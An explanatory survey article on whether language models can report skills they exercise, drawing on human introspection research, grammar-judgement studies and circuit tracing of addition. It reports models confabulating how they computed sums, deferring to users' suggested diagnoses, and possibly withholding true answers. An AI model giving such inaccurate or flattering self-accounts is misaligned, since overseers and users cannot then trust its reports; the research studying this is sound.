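# Skills that language models exercise but cannot describe or report

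## What it means to have a skill without being able to report it

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a language model to choose products on behalf of a hundred fictitious characters. Partway through training, its choices already followed the characters' hidden tastes closely (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match). But when they asked the same model, in a separate conversation, how much each product feature counted, its answers correlated only weakly with its own choices (0.25).

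Researchers find these gaps by measuring what a model does separately from what it states about itself. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own behaviour, method, knowledge or internal state. People often ask for self-reports. A user may ask why a chatbot recommended one laptop over another, and a safety tester may ask whether it recognised a conversation as a test. The model answers fluently in both cases, but its fluency doesn't show whether the answer is true. Psychologists have had the same problem with people's self-reports for more than half a century, and researchers who study models have inherited their methods and some of their mistakes.

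### Human precedents

The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowing in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." A person can recognize a friend's face among thousands without knowing which features they recognized it by. Native speakers follow grammar rules from early childhood that most cannot state even as adults.

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber studied this kind of skill using an artificial grammar, a small diagram of lettered arrows leading from a start point to an end point. Any route through the diagram spells a legal string, such as VXM or MTTV. Some volunteers memorised legal strings and others memorised random ones. Those who had studied the legal strings then had to accept new strings that fitted the grammar and reject those that did not. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, a critical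 review by Shanks and St. John (1994), reports that they sorted 79% of 44 test strings correctly, significantly above chance, but could not report the rules. Reber concluded that people have an unconscious mechanism for learning rules, and that the knowledge it builds up guides their judgements even though they cannot put it into words.

Reber's volunteers could say little about the rules when asked. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described people who readily gave wrong explanations. In one study they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another study 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later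 did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent, and learning the pairs doubled the rate of related answers from 10% to 20% on average. Although the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, they attributed their answer to Tide's fame, its box, or the fact that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by consulting a theory of what usually causes such choices and reporting whatever it makes plausible, rather than by observing the process behind the choice. In one study that fits this explanation, students read an extract from a John Updike novel. Most of those whose extract included a certain passage reported that it had increased the emotional impact, although cutting the passage made no detectable difference. Students who had read the extract without the passage predicted almost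 exactly the same effect. Because their predictions matched the reports so closely, there is no need to suppose that the reports came from introspection. Such reports are usually called confabulation, which means a plausible, sincere-sounding explanation that does not come from the process it claims to describe. A confabulated explanation can still be right by accident, when the real cause is also the obvious one.

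### Two tests for a real gap

Shanks and St. John accepted that people often perform better than they can explain, but they argued that researchers inferred too much from this gap, because it can come from the way the researcher asks. They set two conditions for the questioning. Under the information criterion, the researcher must ask for the information that drives the performance. Under the sensitivity criterion, the questions must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does.

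An experiment from 1987 by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues fails on both counts. Volunteers pressed a button to show in which quadrant of a screen a digit had appeared. In each run of seven trials, the positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 jointly determined the position on trial 7. Over thousands of runs the volunteers got faster on trial 7, and they slowed down again when the experimenters changed the rule, but none of them came close to stating it. However, the experimenters gave credit only for a complete sequence of positions, which nobody needed in order to get faster. If the digit was in quadrant A on trial 6, it was twice as likely to appear next in A or D as in B or C. A volunteer who had noticed only that would speed up and could have described it, but would have been recorded as unaware. The interview was also less sensitive than the speed test, because volunteers had to recall everything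 without the screen, the keys and the rhythm of the task to prompt their memory.

The same two questions undermine much of Reber's result. In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) trained volunteers on grammatical strings and then tested whether they recognised individual letter pairs. Only 3 of the 25 pairs from training seemed less familiar than any new pair. The volunteers were also fairly good at rejecting strings that contained an illegal pair, but very poor at rejecting strings that put legal pairs in the wrong places. Their knowledge therefore consisted mostly of letter pairs, and they could show it when tested on those pairs. Reber had asked his own volunteers for rules that they had probably never learned.

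Part of the original claim still stands. In one later experiment, volunteers who had studied letter strings classified sequences of musical tones built on the same grammar about 5% better than chance, and remembered letter pairs cannot explain that. Reber's side also objected that a recognition test may itself draw on unconscious knowledge. Shanks and St. John replied that without such tests only free description is left, and it is hard to see how that could meet the sensitivity criterion. They conceded that treating recognition as purely conscious is a strong assumption and may be wrong. Researchers who work with language models face a similar choice between recognition and free description, since a model may pick the right description of its behaviour from a list but fail to write one unaided.

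The stockings study has drawn similar criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that shoppers tend to inspect items one at a time from left to right. Suppose each shopper compares every pair with the one before and prefers the newer pair unless it seems worse. If the stockings are identical, the shopper will always choose the right-hand pair. Shoppers who say they chose by quality and deny that position influenced them would then be correct. Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, so the study cannot show that they were unaware of how they chose. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, makes the related argument that sceptics have tested people on the causes of a decision process, when the proper object of introspection is the process itself.

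### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, has forty layers. Each layer recalculates the lists, drawing in information from earlier tokens. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, and they differ for every text. Its weights, roughly 14 billion numbers in Qwen3-14B, determine how the layers calculate and stay the same across conversations unless someone trains the model further. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

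Within this cycle, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If a result first appears in layer 35, it can affect which token the model outputs, and the layers above 35 can still use it while the model processes later tokens. Layer 20 can never access the result itself, only the output token once it has been added to the text. A model can therefore act on information that some of its own layers cannot access.

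In the main stage of training, a program adjusts the model's weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in an enormous quantity of mostly human writing. This procedure never checks a statement against the model's own activations. Where the text contains a person's explanation of a choice, the model does well by predicting that explanation, which is about a human mind. Later stages reward the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. A grader who sees only the text, with no separate measurement of what the model did, will score a plausible false account as highly as a true one.

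Training to predict text does not directly reward a model for describing its own computation accurately, but accurate descriptions can arise anyway. When Atkinson and colleagues continued training their model on choices alone, the match between its reports and its choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83, though they never trained it on reports. We don't yet know how far this extends. In *Introspective Interpretability*, an essay on training models to explain themselves, Li suspects that ordinary training will not produce some kinds of self-report, such as an account of which internal components carried out a computation, but offers this only as an intuition.

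A model can learn a new task in context or through fine-tuning, and the difference matters for what it can report. In in-context learning, the examples are in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might contain six film reviews, each labeled A or B, and a seventh for the model to label. The weights do not change, so whatever the model has learned exists only in its activations for that conversation. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights or, often, trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, while leaving the originals alone. Researchers can later remove some or all of the adapter to see what changes. They can also question a fine-tuned model in a fresh conversation, where it has no examples or earlier answers of its own to reread.

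Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. The model produces it token by token, like any other text, and it can influence the answer because the model reads it. It is not a transcript of the model's activations, even though it looks like a view of the process.

### Accurate, grounded and privileged reports

Li gives the example of a model that suggests diagnoses and favours whatever illness the user has proposed, even when the clinical evidence supports a different one. If the model reports that the user's suggestion influenced its diagnosis, the report is accurate because it matches the model's behaviour. Anyone can check this from the outside by keeping the symptoms fixed and changing the suggestion. Many papers, including Atkinson and colleagues', call such a report "faithful".

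A model's report about itself can be accurate by luck. A model that defers to its users may report this only because it learned from its training text that chatbots tend to defer, in which case it would give the same report even if it never deferred. A report is grounded if the state or process it describes caused it. To test this, a researcher has to change the process and check whether the report changes too. If further training removes the deference and the model still reports it, the earlier report was probably not grounded.

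A model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outsider with the same inputs and background knowledge lacks. The clearest human example comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025). In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, they had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then asked how much weight they had put on each attribute. A statistical model recovered the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who were shown all of a person's choices and offered money for accuracy were worse at naming the weights than the person who had made the choices. The observers had seen everything that the choosers could have inferred from their own behaviour,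 so part of the choosers' accuracy probably came from somewhere else. This result contrasts with Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, but the two need not conflict, because weighing up the features of a home is more deliberate than picking one of four identical objects.

A language model can seem to report on its own activations when it may only be judging the text it reads. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which a model reads short first-person descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her, and has to predict labels that the experimenters derived from its activations. In one version, the labels largely followed whether the action was wrong, which any reader can judge from the sentence. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, the model did little better than if it had always guessed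 the more common label. In another version, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model. Singh and colleagues conclude that these experiments do not establish that models have privileged access to their activations, and whether models introspect in any strong sense is still in dispute.

### Why a report may be missing

Sometimes the information is in the model but not in a form it can use in its reports. The best evidence comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who fine-tuned the forty-layer Qwen3-14B on their choice task. When they trained every layer, the model chose well but could not report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, it still chose well and its reports were markedly more accurate. They hypothesize that the mechanism for producing reports existed before fine-tuning and can use only information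 from the early layers, so a preference that first appears in later layers affects the model's choices but not its reports. If they are right, rewording the question will not help such a model much.

Another model may need only a reworded question, because the researcher asked about the wrong thing. For example, someone might train a model to mark emails as urgent, using examples in which the urgent emails mention a deadline and also happen to contain more exclamation marks. If the model learns to rely on the exclamation marks, a researcher who asks how it treats deadlines will get a denial or a confabulation, and may conclude that the model cannot describe its own rule. This is the same mistake as in the letter-pair example. Researchers can avoid it by changing one feature of the emails at a time to find out which one changes the model's answer, and only then asking the model about that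 feature.

A model may also have learned a stock answer. Li imagines training the diagnostic model to report that it considers only clinically relevant symptoms and ignores what users suggest, in the hope that its behaviour will come to match. If the behaviour does not change, the model will deny a measurable influence. That denial is evidence about the model's training, but it does not show whether the model also has the information needed to answer truthfully.

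Finally, the model may be able to give the true answer but withhold it. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that this could explain some of their own results, since people may have known about the effect of position and denied it to avoid looking foolish. A model that is withholding the answer should reveal it under a different instruction or when the answer has no consequences, whereas a stock answer should stay much the same whoever asks. But a model that withheld something in every conversation would behave exactly like one with a stock answer or one with nothing to report, and a researcher would need evidence from the activations to tell them apart.

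## Grammar: the probabilities a model assigns and the judgements it states

Linguists have long studied grammar by asking native speakers which sentences sound right. Researchers can ask a language model the same question. They can also calculate the exact probability the model assigns to each sentence, which they could never do with a person, and compare those probabilities with the model's answers.

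### Probabilities and minimal pairs

Multiplying a model's probabilities for each successive token of a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Researchers usually add the logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_N | all earlier tokens)

Here w₁ is the first token, and P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. To test one point of grammar, researchers use a minimal pair: two sentences that differ only in the feature that makes one grammatical and the other not. If S₁ is the grammatical sentence, the model's preference for it is

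ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

This example uses invented numbers to compare "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" with the same sentence using "is". The first five words are identical, so their probabilities cancel out. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.06, and gives "on the desk" 0.010 after "are" and 0.008 after "is", ΔDirect is the natural logarithm of (0.30 × 0.010) / (0.06 × 0.008), or about 1.83. The result is positive, so the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

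The sentences have to match closely because an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain why matching works in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* Suppose a speaker chooses a message with probability P(m) and, with some small probability ε, makes a slip that produces one of K faulty versions. The correct sentence then has a probability of roughly P(m), and each faulty version roughly P(m) × ε/K. If both sentences carry the same message, P(m) cancels out and only the effect of the error remains. If they carry different messages, the difference in P(m) can outweigh the effect of the error. The older model GPT-2, for example, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

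### Asking the model instead

By 2023 some linguists were asking chatbots about grammar, and they concluded from the poor answers that the models had not learned it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, objected that a model answering such a question must also interpret the question and report the result of applying what it has learned. A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" might handle every sentence correctly and still fail to answer whether a sentence is grammatical.

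They tested six models: three Flan-T5 models with between 80 million and 3 billion weights, and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. In the simplest task, they measured the probability of a word given only the opening of a sentence, then measured it again after a question that quoted that opening and asked what word was most likely to come next. A model that reported its predictions perfectly would give identical probabilities both times. In other tasks, the models chose the more plausible of two endings, judged single sentences, or picked the better sentence from each of 735 minimal pairs.

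Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the wording of the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Models that could do the grammar task at all did better when given both sentences together than when given only one. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a grammar question does not show that a model has failed to learn the rule. In Shanks and St. John's terms, the question may not be sensitive enough to detect what the model has learned.

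### A comparison with near-identical models

A model's answers may match its probabilities without any self-knowledge, because both may simply be right about English. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed an experiment to distinguish self-knowledge from this shared accuracy. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights and no extra training for the task. They used 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard grammar benchmark, and 378 from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*.

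They measured stated preferences with eight differently worded questions, each of which the model had to answer with "1" or "2". Because models may favour one answer regardless of content, the researchers also reversed the answer options and averaged the results:

ΔMeta = ½ × [(log P("1") − log P("2"), with S₁ listed first) + (log P("2") − log P("1"), with S₁ listed second)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives "1" a probability of 0.80 when the grammatical sentence comes first and 0.60 when it comes second. It prefers "1" both times, so one of its two answers is wrong. But the log-odds of the correct answer are 1.39 and −0.41, and their average is 0.49. This is positive, so the model leans towards the grammatical sentence once its bias towards "1" has cancelled out.

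All the models beat chance by both methods. Those below 70 billion weights did better when the researchers measured probabilities, and the larger ones did better when asked. But the two methods often failed on different pairs. Song and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two methods agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa corrects for chance because two unrelated methods that are each right 90% of the time will still agree on 82% of pairs. Kappa was around 0.25, which in that example would raise agreement from 82% to only 86.5%.

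For the main test, the researchers correlated each model's stated preferences with its own ΔDirect and with that of every other model. They used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since the easy pairs could provide little information. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match them better than they match any other model's. But a model also resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so similarity alone could produce this result. The most useful comparison is therefore with a near-copy, such as one of the OLMo models that learned from the same data in a different order.

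A model's answers matched the probabilities of its near-copies as well as they matched its own. Among the OLMo models, the correlation was about 0.14 with other models' probabilities and about 0.13 with the model's own, a difference well within chance. Across all 21 models, no correlation exceeded 0.25, even between a model's answers and its own probabilities. When the researchers adjusted for how similar each pair of models' probabilities were, models matched themselves slightly less well than the similarity predicted, whereas privileged access would make them match better. The researchers also found no sign of privileged access when they looked only at the largest models.

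This is a strict control, but it could easily miss a weak form of privileged access. Suppose a model's answers correlate with its own probabilities at 0.15, and its probabilities correlate with a near-copy's at 0.95 (an invented figure). Even if the answers matched only because the model drew on its own probabilities, they would still correlate with the near-copy's at 0.15 × 0.95, or about 0.14. A gap of 0.01 is very hard to detect. Less similar models leave more room for an advantage to show, and none appeared there, so the evidence against privileged access does not come only from the near-copy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result is null and that another setting, such as larger closed models, might produce a positive one.

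They also ran a simpler experiment on next-word prediction, using four sets of 1,000 sentence openings, each with two possible endings. Two sets came from Wikipedia and recent news, where one ending was plainly better and most models would agree. The other two consisted of nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct ending, so general knowledge could not make a model's stated answers match its probabilities. Models still showed no advantage in reporting their own preferences. In *Looking Inward* (2024), by contrast, models predicted their own answers better than other models did, but only after fine-tuning for that purpose.

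### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the near-copy comparison on newer models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still relies on Song and colleagues for grammar and describes the wider evidence on privileged access as mixed. The closest follow-up, Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), compares only the accuracy of the two methods. Pasternak tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on 282 pairs of sentences that differ in emphasis. For instance, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not.

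Probabilities beat chance for every model, and the small models did worse when asked to choose between the two sentences, as in earlier studies. But the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked, and the best of them reached 95.3%. Pasternak suspected that the difference in probability was noisy because models rarely add emphasis unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable. To check this, he replaced the capitals and italics with random symbols that no model would normally write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but more with probabilities. The number of cases in which asking did significantly better rose from five to twelve.

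Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, found that models can learn to report facts about their own next-token predictions, such as how uncertain they were, when researchers train them to do so. If models that haven't had this training don't make such reports, that is therefore not a fixed limit.

### Whether the two measures should agree

There are good reasons not to expect a model's stated judgements to always match its probabilities. "Is this sentence grammatical?" is a question about English, and a model could answer it from the grammar books and language forums in its training text. The answer is therefore not a self-report, and a mismatch with the model's probabilities is not a failure of self-knowledge. A foreign learner may likewise know the rule for "is" and "are" and still get it wrong in conversation. Pasternak compares the two measures to comprehension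 and production in people. A model may use different information to interpret a sentence than to write one, and in his view neither measure is the one true test of what it has learned.

Research on activations gives this argument some support. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe, a simple classifier whose only input is a model's activations, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The probe generally outperformed sentence probabilities on human-made grammar benchmarks, but did worse than they did at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. Its scores correlated only weakly with probability. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim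 (2026) found a similar signal in 25 models, and other properties such as plausibility could not fully account for it.

If a model's stated judgements draw on this signal, Song and colleagues may have compared them with the wrong quantity. But a probe shows only that a researcher can extract the information, not that the model uses it to answer. Repeating the near-copy comparison with probe scores in place of probabilities would be one way to test whether it does.

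The argument is much weaker for questions about the model itself. Three of the eight questions were of this kind, including "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" The correct answer depends on the model's own probabilities, so knowing what a grammar book says doesn't justify a wrong answer. Kappa was still around 0.25 across the questions. The main analysis averaged the correlations over all eight, so it might have hidden a small advantage on these three. The next-word experiment, which also asked models what they would write, makes a large advantage unlikely. Part of the gap in grammar thus comes from comparing two different abilities, but the models also showed little sign of being able to report their own preferences.

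### Tacit knowledge

A model's probabilities show that it usually gets agreement right, whatever it can report. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks what more it would take to credit a model with knowledge, and adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge, such as a rule that a program looks up in a database, and behaviour that merely fits a rule. Many rules can fit the same behaviour. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised this problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar.

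Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must represent something, as words do. A single internal mechanism must handle all the cases that share a pattern, a requirement he called causal systematicity. The inputs that share the pattern must also share a property that activates this mechanism. Researchers can test for the mechanism by altering it. If a model has one mechanism for agreement, damaging it should disrupt both "the keys are" and "the children have" without affecting word order. If the model had memorised each phrase separately, the damage would affect only one of them.

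Davies thought that neural networks would fail the third condition, because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. The activations for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" and in "drinking coffee" need not share any exact pattern. Budding replies that similar activations are enough, provided they lead to the same processing. Her main evidence concerns facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The edit also changed the answer to most rewordings of the question, but left most unrelated facts intact.

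Budding acknowledges several weaknesses. The edits sometimes did not carry over to a rewording, or changed an unrelated fact. Another team found that editing other layers worked about as well, so the method may not have located the mechanism. Some philosophers would also not call the result knowledge, because knowing something normally involves believing it and having the relevant concepts. Budding sets this dispute aside and uses "knowledge" to mean a causal structure that explains behaviour. Her doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), still describes the evidence as preliminary.

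Li and Kim cite studies that trace grammatical contrasts such as subject–verb agreement to a few units inside a model, which is the kind of evidence Davies's account requires. But his three conditions concern only what produces the behaviour, so a model could meet them whether or not it can report the rule. To find out whether its stated judgements come from the same mechanism, researchers would have to alter those units and check whether its answers about agreement also change.

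## Addition: the method a model uses and the method it describes

The probabilities in the grammar experiments show which sentence a model prefers, but not how it arrives at the preference. For addition, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of the method that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, uses to get from 36 + 59 to 95. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the longhand method that children learn at school, which does not match what the researchers had traced.

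### How circuit tracing works

Researchers can read all of a model's activations, but each of the neurons that compute them usually responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made up of 30 million "features", very few of which are active on any one token. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as the state of Texas. To check what the features used in addition respond to, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

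For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the final output. They draw these influences as arrows and remove the weak ones to make a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppress or swap a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

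### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path leads to the rough size of the sum and another to its last digit. On the size path, a feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. These figures differ slightly from 59 and 95 because the features respond to broad ranges of numbers. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 9 activates one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which activates one for sums ending in 5. This works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Both paths raise the probability of 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the size estimate only has to be close enough to pick 95 over 85 and 105.

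In longhand addition, the tens digit comes from adding 3, 5 and the 1 carried from the ones column. The model gets it from the estimate instead, and no step in the graph carries a 1.

Interventions on the model broadly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which was still about the right size and ended in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the graph was better at predicting which digit would change than what the new digit would be.

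The same features work in text that contains no written sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

### What the model reported

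Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in conversation, telling it to answer in one word, and it answered 95. When asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. The model's explanation of this answer was therefore inaccurate, though not entirely, since both methods combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. The carrying and the separate addition of the tens have no counterpart in the graph.

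Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the two methods may differ because a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do sums internally without such guidance. If so, the model's explanation is a confabulation, like those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. The graph shows only how the model produced the answer, not how it produced the explanation, so this account is still a conjecture.

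The model may also have had no way to report the method. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that models can put a small set of their internal representations into words, but not the much larger volume of their other processing. If the addition features lie outside that set, the model could use them without being able to describe them. Similarly, the eight models in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) could only guess at changes to their computation, although probes detected those changes in their activations.

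Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model lacks "metacognitive" insight into this skill. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because they quote a single explanation and don't report how often the model's explanations differ from its method. Their own method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Even a successful graph captures a small fraction of the computation. It doesn't explain why the model draws information from particular earlier tokens, and wherever the substitute model fails to match the original, part of the computation can't be interpreted. The interventions make the two paths hard to dismiss, but a carrying step could exist in the part that the graph leaves out.

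Some models have information about carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that probes can detect carries in a model's activations, but did not show that the model uses them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) also found detectable carries in Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. Dalton then tried to change them, using pairs of sums in which reversing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Swapping a specially selected part of the activations between the two sums gave the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 pairs for the fully trained model, and in 1.6% for an earlier version. Swapping whole activations at a chosen layer never gave the predicted answer.

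Dalton may have altered the wrong place, so these failures don't prove that the model ignores its carries. But the digits alone determine whether 6 + 9 produces a carry, so a probe might compute this from activations that the model uses for something else. Neither study examined Haiku.

### Adding with dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and found a method even further from longhand. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B could add two numbers below 100 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. In all three, a formula with nine terms captured most of what the model used from its activations for a number a:

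helix(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a fixed table of weights that converts the nine terms into the model's much longer list of activations. The first term grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial that returns to its starting point after every T numbers. Combined with the first term, each pair traces a helix, because the point climbs as it circles.

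The models appear to add by turning these dials, a method known as the Clock algorithm. To add 36 and 59 on the ten-position dial, the hand starts at 6 and turns nine positions, past 0 to 5, the last digit of the sum. The hundred-position dial gives 95 directly, but its positions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would change the answer. The last digit is much easier to read on the ten-position dial, where neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, components mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices together at the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

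To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the nine-term helix approximation of the right number's activations. At the most effective layer, this raised the correct answer's logit, the score from which the model calculates that answer's probability, by an average of 7.21. Inserting the right number's real activations raised it by 8.34, while a nine-term formula built from powers of the number raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

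The researchers could not determine how the layers combine two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but could not isolate that calculation. The evidence for the Clock was weaker in Llama than in the other two models. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time would need extra steps.

Textbook writers explain addition with columns and carrying because pupils can follow those steps on paper. They have no reason to describe turning several dials at once, or combining a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit. A model that learned to explain addition from such books would have many descriptions of longhand addition to imitate and hardly any of its own method. Research papers now describe both the helix and the parallel paths, so a newer model might repeat one of those descriptions from its training text.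 That report could be accurate without being grounded in the model's own computation.

### Justifying an answer or describing a process

The question "How did you get that?" may ask for the process that produced an answer or for steps that justify it. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person asked to show their work for 4 + 7, who may recall the answer from memory and only then write down intermediate steps to justify it. Haiku's reply is a correct justification. Anyone can use it to check that 36 + 59 is 95, which is probably what most people who ask a chatbot this question want.

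The reply is in the first person and past tense, so it reads as a description of a process, but people also write "I carried the 1" when they are only showing that a sum is right. Because the question was ambiguous, this one exchange cannot show whether the model lacked information about its process or answered a different question. A clearer test would tell the model not to give a school method and ask about the process itself, such as whether the tens digit depended on a carry.

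The instruction to answer in one word also kept Haiku from writing out its steps first. When a model does write them out, the written carry could be part of the computation. Kang and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, using 256 chains of thought for three-digit sums. To add 111 and 435, for example, the chain adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers would change the 511 to 611 just before the model added 30, and see whether it wrote 641 or 541.

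The model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average across the steps tested. Even when it only had to copy out the finished total, it copied an altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original, so it did not depend on the written figure alone. In another experiment, the researchers let the model continue freely after the change and read 60 of the results. The model openly corrected the error in 44 of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 2. In the other 14, it reached the right answer by inventing a detour or ignoring what it had written, which suggests that it was justifying an answer it already had. The 44 corrections are harder to interpret, since the model may have checked the step itself or noticed that it conflicted with an answer it had already computed.

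Altering a number may itself change how the model works. A model's attention patterns determine how much information each token draws from earlier ones. For one of the steps, when Kang and colleagues forced the model to use attention patterns from unaltered sums, it followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when they left its attention alone. With patterns from other altered sums, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention patterns did not by itself cause the rise. The model apparently draws less on a number that looks wrong, so the 39.3% may underestimate how much it normally relies on its written steps.

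Dalton blocked the model from drawing on parts of its chain of thought, rather than using false numbers. Hiding a step that used a carry disrupted the answer no more than hiding a random step, possibly because the previous step usually stated the carry too. When he hid both steps, the fully trained Olmo model changed the relevant digit significantly more often than when he hid a random pair. Other digits also changed, so he could not attribute the whole effect to the missing carry. Still, this is evidence that when a model writes "carry the 1" before answering, it may use those words to reach the answer.

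The effect of a written step depends largely on how hard the sum is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia (2026) altered single steps in three models' reasoning on mathematics and general reasoning questions, and found that the written steps constrained what the model wrote next more tightly on tasks it found harder. Haiku can do 36 + 59 without writing anything down, so a written carry might make little difference there but matter a great deal in a six-digit sum.

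### Checking explanations of other computations

Some traced computations do match the steps a model writes. When Claude wrote out a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. But when the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin", and swapping the Texas features for California ones changes the answer to "Sacramento". If Haiku explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, its account would match an important part of its computation, although the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

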